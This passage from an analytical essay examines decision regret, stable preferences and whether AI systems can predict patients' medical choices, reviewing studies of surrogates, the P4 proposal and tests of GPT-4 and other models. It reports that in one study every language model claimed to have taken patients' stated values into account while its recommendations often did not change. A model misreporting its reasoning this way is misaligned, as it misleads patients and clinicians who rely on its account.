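At first sight, the trials seem to contradict the orthopaedic study. If aids lead to more informed choices that match people's values, and such choices lead to less regret, aids should reduce regret. But this effect would be small even if the orthopaedic difference were entirely causal. Suppose an informed, concordant choice lowers a person's regret by 10 points, and an aid raises the share of people who make one from 30% to 50%. Only the extra 20% benefit, so the average falls by

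0.20 × 10 = 2 points

which is within Cochrane's confidence interval.

The same problem arises if researchers count the people who have regret. On the conference report's figures of 5.2% and 15.0%, the aid in this example would reduce the share with regret from about 12% to 10%. A trial would need roughly 8,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, more than twice the number in all 22 trials combined.

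The trials put a rough limit on how strong the effect could be. If the aids raised the share of informed, concordant choices by 20 percentage points and affected regret only in this way, a reduction in regret of more than about 15 points per person would be hard to reconcile with the pooled result. Smaller effects, or none, remain possible.

Low regret in both groups also leaves decision aids little room to reduce it. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of fertility decisions after a cancer diagnosis, includes three studies that compared aids with other information or usual care. Four to six weeks after the women joined the studies, average regret was 14 to 20 points in the control groups and 14 to 24 in the aid groups.

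Follow-up may also be too short. At six months, a knee patient knows how painful her recovery was, but not whether the joint will last 20 years. The timing may also affect which treatment patients regret more. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* describes research in which people looking back over the past week more often recalled regretting something they did, while people looking back over a year more often mentioned something they failed to do. A patient who turns down surgery might therefore feel less regret at first than one who has it, and more later.

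One recent trial did find a large difference in regret. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* compared an AI-enabled decision aid with education alone. After six to nine months, average regret was 18.2 with the aid and 27.2 without it, and treatment matched preferences for 91% of patients with the aid and 76% without it. Better matching alone could hardly explain the 9-point difference in regret. The share of patients with a matching treatment was only about 15 percentage points higher in the aid group, so each of those additional patients would have needed to score about 60 points lower on regret. The aid group also had much better physical function (69.5 compared with 47), which is a more likely reason for their lower regret, though it is not clear why an aid would improve function so much.

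### A good choice with a bad result

Suppose Anna and Ben each have a knee replaced. Anna has read about the risks, compared surgery with physiotherapy and decided that walking without pain is worth a small chance of infection. She gets an infection, needs another operation and ends up walking worse than before. Ben books surgery because a colleague recommended it. He believes an artificial joint lasts forever and has never heard of the risks, but his operation goes perfectly.

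The table gives two possible sets of answers for Anna, one in which her result affects how she sees the decision and one in which she judges it only by what she knew at the time. The scores are shown after reversal, so higher numbers always mean more regret.

| Statement | Anna, affected by the result | Anna, judging only the decision | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was right | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| She or he regrets it | 75 | 0 | 0 |
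| She or he would choose it again | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| It did a lot of harm | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| It was wise | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Regret score** | **70** | **20** | **0** |

Anna made the better decision but has more regret. Even if she ignores hindsight, she has to agree that the choice did her a lot of harm. The statement about choosing again is also ambiguous, because she would make the same choice with the information she had then, but not if she knew she would get an infection.

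In 2002 the psychologists Terry Connolly and Marcel Zeelenberg divided regret into two parts, comparing the result with what might have been and blaming oneself for a poor decision. Anna can wish she had chosen physiotherapy without blaming herself. The Decision Regret Scale combines both parts into one score, although only self-blame implies she thinks she decided badly.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome, even when the decision is someone else's. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People rated the decision as better when told the patient had survived than when told he had died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions.

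A bad result may also affect what patients remember. The patients in *I'd never have that operation again* felt that their foot or ankle surgery had gone badly. They often regretted it and did not recall being offered other treatments. The study included no patients with good results for comparison, so it can't show whether the surgeons had failed to mention alternatives or the patients had forgotten.

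### Low regret without a good choice

Ben's regret score is low because his result was good, but people can also have little regret after a bad result. Over time they may *adapt*, as many dialysis patients do. Someone left with a stiff knee may find new hobbies and stop thinking about the operation. Her contentment is real, and it would be wrong to tell her she ought to be unhappy. But it doesn't show that surgery was the better choice, since she might have adapted equally well to living with arthritis.

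The experiments on choice and self-justification suggest that people may also come to value an option more because they chose it. Whether they can still change their minds seems to matter too. In a 2002 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, photography students chose one of their prints to keep, and those who could not exchange it liked it more than those who had a few days to change their minds. A knee replacement is permanent, while a patient having physiotherapy can always reconsider surgery, so surgical patients might report less regret partly because they cannot reverse their choice.

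Regret also depends on the patient's general state of mind. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* found that people with more regret tended to have worse physical and mental health, and suggested that personality may strongly influence the score. A depressed patient may regret many of her decisions, including good ones.

A low regret score is weak evidence that someone would endorse a choice after being informed and thinking it over, because regret also depends on how the treatment turned out. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing patients who had the same treatment and the same result. If well-informed patients who get an infection have less regret than poorly informed patients who also get one, luck in avoiding infection cannot explain the difference. Researchers could also ask patients whether they decided well given what they knew,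 and whether they would have wanted to know anything else.

### How long preferences last

A patient may also stop approving of a choice because her preferences have changed. Researchers have studied this mainly in end-of-life care, where doctors often have to rely on wishes the patient recorded earlier. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies in which people stated their preferences about such care more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with enough data, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same.

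In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. They argue that earlier reviews found stability because those reviews relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count change. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she changes her answer even once during a study. Suppose that every time researchers repeat a question, each patient has a 15% chance of giving a different answer from the time before. After one repetition, 15% have changed. After six repetitions, the share who have changed at least once is

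1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62%

although people are no more changeable in the longer study. Murali and colleagues' own results fit this pattern. Among the 15 studies they rated as good, each additional assessment raised the share of patients who changed by about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 12), while the total length of follow-up made no clear difference. They treat this analysis as exploratory because it includes so few studies.

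The changes need not be only random errors. Murali and colleagues found that patients' preferences changed with their health, emotions and understanding of how ill they were. In a study they cite, terminally ill patients rated their will to live every 12 hours, and the ratings rose and fell with how the patients felt. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded in advance.

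The reason for a change of preference affects how much it counts against the earlier choice. If a patient asks for aggressive treatment while she wrongly believes it will cure her, and changes her mind on learning that it won't, her later preference is the better guide to what she would endorse on reflection. But a patient who gives up on treatment during a night of severe pain may want it again the next morning, so her most recent answer when the doctors act may not be the best guide.

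These findings may not apply directly to the knee patient. According to *The stability of treatment preferences*, a study of people with advanced cancer, most earlier evidence came from hypothetical scenarios and from patients with other conditions. Someone who imagines being on a ventilator may have less settled views than someone who has lived with a painful knee for years. But changes in preference limit how closely treatments and preferences can match in any follow-up study. If a fifth of patients change their preference within six months, a fifth of the treatments will no longer match when researchers ask again, even if every patient got the treatment she wanted on the day she decided.

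## Studies that predict what a patient would choose

Some patients can no longer say which treatment they want. Suppose the knee patient has a severe stroke and cannot understand questions, and her doctors need to know whether to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart stops. If she has left no written instructions (an *advance directive*), a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, has to decide for her. Doctors often ask surrogates to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. Her daughter, for example, would have to predict her choice, as an AI system would. Researchers have tested such predictions for decades.

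### How accurate surrogates are

To test surrogates, researchers describe an imagined illness to patients who can still decide and ask which treatments they would want. They separately ask each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Accuracy is the percentage of predictions that match.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviews 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 imagined situations. Surrogates predicted 68% of the patients' answers correctly. They did no better when the patient had picked them for the role or had already discussed her wishes with them.

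*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) lists studies in which surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study of 235 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 71% of the time for severe dementia but only 36% of the time for a stroke. In another study, of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had talked about end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate, so a thorough conversation may help even if conversations in general do not.

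In an experiment with 14 pairs of patients and surrogates, 100% of the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who only heard a description. The result is tentative because the sample is so small, but it suggests that some surrogates predict incorrectly because they cannot picture the illness, not because they don't know the patient.

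Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. In *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over predicted how their partners would rate the importance of 11 aspects of the end of life, such as not dying alone, on a four-point scale. On average, they matched 5.1 of the 11 ratings exactly (46%). The average rose to 8.6 (78%) when a match required only that both answers fall on the same side of the line between "important" and "not important". More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

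The participants also predicted their partner's answers to three yes-or-no questions about treatment, and got an average of 1.9 right. Most people in the sample gave the same answers to these questions: 63.3% wanted CPR, 94.6% wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if recovery was unlikely, and 59.1% would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. Someone who knew nothing about any of the partners, and simply gave the most common answer each time, would average about

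0.633 + 0.946 + 0.591 ≈ 2.2

correct answers out of three, which is better than the partners did. The comparison is slightly unfair to the partners, who could also answer "don't know". Still, it helps to explain why some researchers describe surrogates as barely better than chance. An accuracy of 68% easily beats tossing a coin, but it may not beat knowing what most people want.

### Predicting from similar people

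In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using this kind of knowledge in a *Patient Preference Predictor*. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public about their age, sex, religion, health, experiences and values, and about which treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely someone with the knee patient's characteristics is to want CPR after a severe stroke.

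The calculation is similar to the regressions researchers use to measure values concordance, but here the patient has not made a choice to compare with the estimate.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the predictor. The knee patient's daughter and doctors could treat its estimate as one more thing to discuss, follow it unless the daughter objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values. Under the third role, the daughter's objection alone would not be enough to set the estimate aside.

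Critics replied that even an accurate estimate may not respect the patient. If the model recommends withholding CPR because most 66-year-old women with her background would refuse it, her own reasons play no part in the decision. She might also have objected to being decided for in this way, whatever the result.

### A model of one patient

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to meet these objections with the P4, a language model trained on the patient's own material. Wendler and Rid are among the co-authors.

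Developers would start with a general language model and *fine-tune* it, training it further on a smaller collection of text. For the knee patient, the text could include her emails, her medical records and transcripts of her conversations with doctors. If she had agreed while she was well, the text could also include her answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses, or her choices in exercises like conjoint analysis. Developers could give her medical records more influence than her shopping history by training the model on them more times.

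Her daughter could then ask the model whether her mother would want CPR. Earp and colleagues also want it to predict how strongly the mother would hold this preference and how much she would want her family involved in the decision. They argue that a personal model could be right about a patient with unusual views, whom a survey-based predictor would treat as typical. They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence comes mostly from other kinds of prediction, such as how people rate films.

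### Tests of prediction

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working predictor that uses machine learning. The researchers used data from 1,811 people in the same Swiss survey that Meier and colleagues used to predict whether each person would want CPR. They built one model from demographic data, another from data that hospitals are likely to have, and a third from richer information about each person's preferences. To test each model on people it had not been trained on, they split the sample into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

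All three models did better than the participants' partners, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%. In Meier and colleagues' smaller sample, a guess of "yes" for everyone would have been right 63.3% of the time. If the proportion was similar in the full sample, the best model avoided only about a fifth of the mistakes that this guess would make:

(70.6 − 63.3) / (100 − 63.3) ≈ 0.20

Other researchers have given a language model examples of a person's past choices and asked it to predict the next one. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and reported the results in a 2025 conference abstract, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, and a later journal article, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* Each question offered two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term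 survival, limits on health, and cost. Given 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with about 70% accuracy. With only five examples, accuracy was 53%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The conference abstract compares this favourably with an accuracy of 50% for typical caregivers, well below the 68% in the 2006 review. In the journal article, Cheng and colleagues claim only that GPT-4 is about as accurate as surrogates.

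GPT-4 had to predict the answers of 50 artificial patients, which the researchers generated from the responses of real people with a history of cancer. The researchers also used artificial patients in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a 2026 conference abstract on choosing between donor kidneys. Each of the 605 artificial patients made six choices. GPT-4 predicted one choice correctly for 75.5% of them after seeing one of the patient's other choices, and for 80.0% after seeing all five.

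To generate the kidney choices, the researchers used a *mixed logit* model. Each artificial patient gets her own weights for features such as how long the kidney will work well and how long she must wait for it. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives a total value V for each kidney. In a model of this kind, the chance that she picks kidney A over kidney B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

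If A is worth one unit more to her than B, she picks A about 73% of the time. If the researchers drew each choice at random using the formula's probabilities, even someone who knew her weights exactly would be wrong about such a choice about 27% of the time. An accuracy of 80% could therefore be close to the best possible result or well short of it.

It is also unclear how much GPT-4 learned about individuals. Nearly everyone prefers a kidney that works for longer, so a model could get many answers right without seeing any of a patient's earlier choices. The abstract doesn't report how GPT-4 performed without them. Going from one example to five added only 4.5 percentage points.

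*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of real people's choices, gives more reason for doubt, although it concerns moral judgements about which patient should receive a kidney, not choices about one's own treatment. Showing language models examples of a person's judgements did little or nothing to systematically improve their predictions of her other judgements. A small neural network trained separately on each person's examples reached 82%, or 76% in a version of the task that allowed for indecision. The roughly 20 examples per person evidently contained useful information that the language models failed to use. Cheng and colleagues' abstracts report no comparison with a simple model, although one would be easy to run on their data.

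Some members of Earp's team are now developing a prototype. According to *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, participants and an early version of the system agreed 86.7% of the time. The page does not include the number of participants or whether they saw the system's suggestion before answering. If they did, some of the agreement may be compliance, as in the experiments on values exercises.

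*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), which the project page cites, describes an AI agent that uses GPT-4o to help people plan for future care. Participants worked through five situations involving CPR, such as being confined to bed after chemotherapy. The software added their answers from each round to the instructions for the next, and the model returned a yes-or-no decision on CPR with its reasons. The researchers simulated training because actual fine-tuning would have been too slow for a live conversation. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4 as they proposed it.

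Earp and colleagues also cite a study by Joon Park and colleagues, who gave language models transcripts of long interviews and had them answer surveys as the person interviewed. The accuracy of about 85% that Earp and colleagues quote is the models' raw accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so the raw accuracy was lower. This is a sensible way to allow for unstable preferences, but the result is not directly comparable with the 68% for surrogates.

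### Responding to stated values

A language model could also go wrong when the patient can tell it what she cares about. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this with two cases based on real medical notes, one about cancer and one about heart disease. He added one of 12 statements about what the patient valued, for example that quality of life mattered more to her than length of life, and included a control version with no statement. Four language models each recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive that recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

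For eight of the statements, Basu had decided in advance whether the rating should rise or fall. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the expected direction. GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's did so 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro's 62.5%. The average change ranged from about 0.5 points for Gemini to 1.1 for DeepSeek, or 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum, although the article also gives this range as 3% to 7%. Whenever the patient stated values, every model's output included a claim to have taken them into account.

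The gap between what the models reported and what they recommended is a useful warning, but Basu's measure can make a model look less responsive than it is. Claude and Gemini started from an average rating of 2, so their ratings could fall by only one point for a patient who wanted gentler treatment. There were also only two cases, and keeping the same recommendation may sometimes have been correct, since a patient with chest pain may need the same urgent test whatever she values.

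Basu then tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to pay more attention to values, using only the heart case. With the best two, the model's responses matched the expected direction on five of eight statements, up from four. Telling the model to list the patient's values before reasoning about treatment slightly reduced the average change in its ratings.

### What counted as the right answer

These studies use the word "accuracy" for agreement with very different things.

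| Study | Who or what predicted or responded | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* | Surrogates | The patient's answer about an imagined illness | 68% |
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | Models trained on a survey | The person's survey answer about CPR | Up to 70.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | GPT-4 | An artificial patient's choice | About 70% |
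| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | GPT-4 | An artificial patient's choice | 75.5% to 80.0% |
| NUS Medicine | A language model | Agreement with the participant | 86.7% |
| Basu | Four language models | A change in the direction Basu expected | 62.5% to 100% |

None of these studies reports checking whether the people whose answers served as the standard understood the treatments, or whether those answers fitted what they cared about. Cheng and colleagues' work and Basu's included no patients whose understanding or values could be checked.

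The omission matters because people often change their minds about CPR when they learn how seldom it succeeds. In 1994 Donald Murphy and colleagues asked 287 older patients whether they would want CPR if their heart stopped during an acute illness. At first 41% wanted it, but this fell to 22% after the researchers told them the chance of surviving to leave hospital.

Suppose 100 patients answer in these proportions, and everyone who changes her mind switches from yes to no. One model correctly predicts every first answer, and another every informed answer.

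| | Score against first answers | Score against informed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts first answers | 100% | 81% |
| Model that predicts informed answers | 81% | 100% |

In the tests of predictors with real people in the table above, nobody made sure that the participants were informed, so all of these tests resemble the first column. Scored against that column, the first model is perfect, although it would recommend CPR for 19 patients who would refuse it if they knew the facts, and the second model would seem to make 19 mistakes. A personal model could have the same fault as the first. If the knee patient had often written to friends that an artificial joint lasts forever, a model trained on her emails might correctly predict that she would choose surgery because of that false belief.

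Even an informed answer may not fit a patient's values in the situation where doctors would use it. According to Meier and colleagues, respondents to the Swiss survey said whether they would want CPR in their *current* state of health. The knee patient might say yes because her husband depends on her. After a severe stroke, she could no longer look after him, so that reason would no longer apply. A predictor that reproduced her survey answer would count as accurate but might lead her doctors to do the opposite of what she wanted.

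Substituted judgment sets a higher standard than these tests do. Funer and Hempeler quote a description of it as reconstructing the *autonomous* decision the patient would have made, and people usually think an autonomous medical decision must be informed. A survey answer is a convenient proxy for that decision, much as an attitude is for values.

In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify a prediction about a patient who has lost the ability to decide. Even if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. They suggest comparing relatives and predictors on the same imagined situations, and also studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make a prediction from earlier data, ask the person what she wants shortly before she loses capacity, and ask again if she recovers. This would be more realistic than a survey of healthy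 people, but researchers would also need to test her knowledge to show whether her answers were informed.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personal predictor would be of little use even if it often gave the right answer. If the patient's emails and other records show what she would want, her family should read them instead of using a model. Otherwise, the model has to rely on patterns in its general training data, which describe other people.

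Marchegiani's example is Alice, who has brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, she wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than living like that on a machine. A fine-tuned model might correctly answer that she would refuse life support. But from the original message, her family could also tell when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was serious.

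In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant, but the model still produces an answer. The answer may sound like her, because fine-tuning is good at copying a person's style, so her family could easily mistake a guess about the general population for her own wish. With Rid and Wendler's predictor, they would at least know that the estimate came from other people's answers.

In the most realistic version, the evidence conflicts. For years Alice's church taught her that withdrawing life support is a sin, and she often repeated this in messages and online. Recently she told a friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept this from her family. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to favour the view that appears most often, and so to miss the change. Giving recent or private messages more weight would not solve this, because Alice was expressing both views in private messages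 at around the same time.

Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a *Patient Preference Retriever*. It would search Alice's records for passages related to the decision and quote them, with dates and links, in two lists, one for treatment and one against. Her family and doctors would then weigh the passages. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since the search might show her family evidence of an affair or reveal what her friends had told her in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

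Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, but it discusses some of the same issues. One worry is that a model might revert to its general training. They respond that this depends on how developers fine-tune it, and that only experiments can settle how often it would happen. They also think a predictor could give reasons. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which a patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. His family could then judge whether the email was relevant.

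That answer works only if the email exists. Language models sometimes invent sources, and Marchegiani points out that there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output back to a particular document. To give trustworthy reasons, a predictor would therefore need something like Marchegiani's retriever to find the documents, so the two proposals are less opposed than they seem.

Earp and colleagues' best argument for a predictor is that relatives are often wrong about what a patient would choose, many find the responsibility distressing, and some patients have no relatives. No surrogate can offer the certainty that some critics demand from a predictor. This is a good reason to build and test a predictor, but not to rely on it before anyone has shown that it does better than relatives or than always guessing the most common answer.

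Marchegiani's dilemma also leaves out the possibility that a patient's records contain many weak clues, none of which settles the question alone. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, no single past judgement showed how a person would decide the next case, but a small model could predict the decision fairly well by combining about 20 of them. A family given only a list of those judgements would have to combine them itself. So the claim that a predictor is unnecessary is weak when the patient has answered a series of structured questions. It is much stronger for a model trained on emails and social media, because nobody has shown that such material contains enough clues about which medical treatment a patient would choose.

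The retriever also has to make inferences. In Marchegiani's sample output, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears as evidence that she might refuse life support, and a remark that her faith is important to her appears as evidence that she might want it. Neither is about life support, so sorting them this way assumes that organ donors and religious people tend to have certain views on it, which is the kind of reasoning Marchegiani objects to in a predictor. Alice's family can at least see this evidence and disagree with how it was sorted.

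Funer and Hempeler raise a different objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. A patient who writes an advance directive makes a decision and authorises others to act on it, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what she might have decided. They therefore want surrogates to follow her explicit instructions first, use predictions only where there are none, and act in her best interests if nobody knows anything about her values. They would like developers to put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting their choices.

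Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion by two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that a predictor could also draft an advance directive while the patient can still correct it. The knee patient could have read such a draft before her stroke, asked her doctor how often CPR works, and crossed out whatever she disagreed with.

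## Using the measures to test predictions of reflective endorsement

AI researchers do not seem to have used the medical measures to test whether a model can predict what people would endorse after learning the facts and thinking them over. A medical or psychological journal may contain such a study, but the AI literature seems to contain only related work. For example, *Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations* (2025) compared an AI system's scores for conversations between doctors and patients with the patients' scores on the Decisional Conflict Scale. It tested whether the system could detect shared decision making, not whether it could predict a decision. The study design below is therefore an untested proposal based on the medical evidence.

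### The nearest AI research

Kanwal and Tran, who define reflective endorsement as low dissatisfaction in hindsight, leave open how to measure a person's dissatisfaction. Researchers could ask her or infer it from her behaviour, and they would also have to decide which past events could have gone differently. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, and the result may depend on which of these the researchers consult. If the knee patient chose physiotherapy, she might wish on a bad night that she had had the operation but still think staying at home was right for her husband.

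The medical measures could fill some of these gaps, since several of Kanwal and Tran's requirements have a rough medical counterpart.

| What Kanwal and Tran require of an AI system | Nearest medical measure |
|---|---|
| The person is not too dissatisfied in hindsight | Decision regret, or the same question asked again later |
| Factual errors that affect her preferences do not grow | Knowledge test |
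| Her wants, goals and values do not come into lasting conflict | Values concordance |
| Her preferences do not move too far or too fast, compared with a baseline | Randomised comparison with usual care |

The match is loosest in the third row. Concordance compares a person's values with one choice, while Kanwal and Tran want to compare what different layers of her preferences would lead her to do.

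Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked people to judge a model's account of what they want. They ran one experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449. Each participant made 20 choices between two actions or two films, and a model used these choices to estimate the person's preferences on ten dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. In each experiment, two of the three groups could also correct the model as they went along. One group kept or removed statements about what they seemed to like, and the other changed the strength of each statement.

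At the end, participants in these two groups compared two summaries of their preferences, one from a model that used their corrections and one from a model that ignored them. They also rated the accuracy of one new prediction from each model. In three of the four groups that made corrections, the corrections improved the model's accuracy on choices it had not seen. Among the 151 people who kept or removed statements about films, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. They still preferred the summary that used their corrections and rated that model's prediction as more accurate.

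This preference is understandable, because the summary drew on what participants had just told the model. A technical complication is that Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy with settings they chose afterwards, while participants judged summaries and predictions made with the original settings. Even so, the result is a good reason not to test a prediction by showing it to the person and asking if it sounds right. The experiment also gave participants no new facts to reflect on between their choices and the predictions, so it did not test what they would want once they knew more.

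Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested predictions of how views change after information, but they compared group averages. They used data from a 2019 event at which 526 American voters answered a survey, received balanced briefings, discussed the issues and answered the survey again. The researchers gave language models each voter's demographic details and had them answer in that voter's place, before and after the briefing. On questions about the opposing party, scored from 0 to 10, the voters' average fell by 0.21 points, meaning they became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1's average rose by 0.50, the averages of three other models fell by 1.04 to 1.42, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed.

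The voters talked to one another, while the models in the main test only read the briefing, so the conditions were not quite the same. A group average can also hide mistakes about individuals. If 100 people switch from yes to no and another 100 from no to yes, the average stays the same, so a model that predicted no change for anyone would match the average exactly but be wrong about 200 people.

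### A study step by step

Suppose researchers want to test a model on people with knee osteoarthritis, and the question is whether each person wants a joint replacement within the next year. They randomly assign people to an informed group and an uninformed group. For the informed group, they take these steps:

1. **Record the first answer.** The patient answers yes or no before she gets any new information.
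2. **Seal the prediction.** The model receives her first answer and any records she has agreed to share. It predicts what she will answer after reading a decision aid and having two weeks to think. An outside body stores the prediction, and neither the patient nor the staff see it.
3. **Inform her.** She reads a decision aid that the model had no part in writing.
4. **Test her knowledge.** The researchers have already fixed the questions and the pass mark.
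5. **Ask about her values separately.** An interviewer who has not seen the prediction asks what matters to her, without suggesting which treatment would fit.
6. **Record the choice.** After the two weeks she answers the original question again. Later, the researchers check whether she had the operation.
7. **Ask again months later.** They repeat the question after six months, and also ask whether she thinks she decided well given what she knew.

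The uninformed group goes through the same steps but reads a text of similar length on an unrelated subject. In a study with real patients, this group would still get their usual care and would receive the decision aid when the study ended.

Sealing the prediction prevents the patient from simply going along with it, and prevents the researchers from deciding afterwards that she needed another month of reflection. The researchers should also seal rival predictions, including the most common answer among similar patients, the output of a simple statistical model, and "no change". *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), a study of priorities for heart transplants, found that predictors based on large language models were no more accurate than a weighted sum of each person's priorities, even though the predictors could also use people's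 written explanations.

The information has to come from a source other than the model being tested, because a model that informs people can also persuade them and so make its own prediction come true. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models, most about policy proposals and the rest about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On average, their opinions moved in similar directions to those of people who had deliberated with other citizens, so the influence was not obviously harmful, but it would still spoil a test of prediction. Using another company's model to inform people would not clearly solve the problem, since Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models moved opinions.

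The uninformed group shows how many people would have changed their answer without the information. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imagined patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same pairs about 6% to 20% of the time. They were less consistent on pairs they found harder to decide. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) also found that people's answers to moral choices were unstable when they were asked on ten occasions over two weeks.

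Models need a similar check. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess, the average answers of GPT-5.1 and Gemini still moved by 0.75 points, more than three times as far as the real voters' answers moved after the event. In the knee study, researchers could ask the model to predict each person's answer with and without the decision aid. If the two predictions are always the same, the model has not predicted the effect of the information.

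Dropout will be a problem. Of the 1,227 participants who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five, although sessions were at most three days apart. Researchers who want answers from 1,000 people after six months have to start with many more, and the participants who stay may be unusually sure of their choice.

### An example with 1,000 people

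Suppose 1,000 people complete the informed part of the study and 200 of them change their answer. Predicting "no change" for everyone would be right for the other 800. The model is right about 750 of the 800 who keep their first answer and 90 of the 200 who change theirs. After receiving the information, 500 people pass both the knowledge test and a test of whether their choice matches their values. Of these, 120 changed their answer. The model is right about 350 of the 380 who did not change and 48 of the 120 who did.

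| Group | People | Changed their answer | "No change" is right | Model is right | Model is right about those who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | 84% | 45% |
| Passed both tests | 500 | 120 | 76% | 79.6% | 40% |
| Failed at least one | 500 | 80 | 84% | 88.4% | 52.5% |

The model's accuracy of 84% is only four percentage points higher than the 80% anyone could get without knowing anything about the people in the study. It makes 160 mistakes instead of 200, a fifth fewer, because it correctly predicts 90 changes and wrongly predicts 50.

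The model identifies only 45% of the people who change, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is to find out what information would do to someone's view. It is still better than a coin toss, which would identify half of those who change but also wrongly predict a change for half of those who don't. The model makes that mistake with only 50 people out of 800, or about 6%.

The people who passed both tests matter most, because their answers come closest to reflective endorsement. For them, the model is right 79.6% of the time, compared with 76% for "no change". It correctly predicted 48 changes and wrongly predicted 30, so its advantage comes from only 18 people. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 3.6 percentage points runs from about 0.2 to 7, so the true gain could be close to zero. Overall accuracy alone would not show that the model does best, at 88.4%, with people who misunderstood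 the facts or whose choice did not match their values.

Among people who passed both tests, the model predicts that 78 will change their answer, and 48 of them do. If an AI system had acted on these predictions and overridden all 78 first answers, it would have gone against the considered view of the 30 people who kept their first answer.

Now suppose that 120 of 1,000 people in the uninformed group change their answer. Information then accounts for roughly 80 of the 200 changes in the informed group, and the other 120 might have happened anyway. A model that predicted exactly those 80 changes would score 88%. The 84% therefore looks better than it did, since understanding the effect of information could add perhaps only eight percentage points to the score for predicting "no change". This ceiling is only rough, because ordinary wavering is partly predictable too. For example, people who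 find a question hard are more likely to waver.

### The bias from selecting people afterwards

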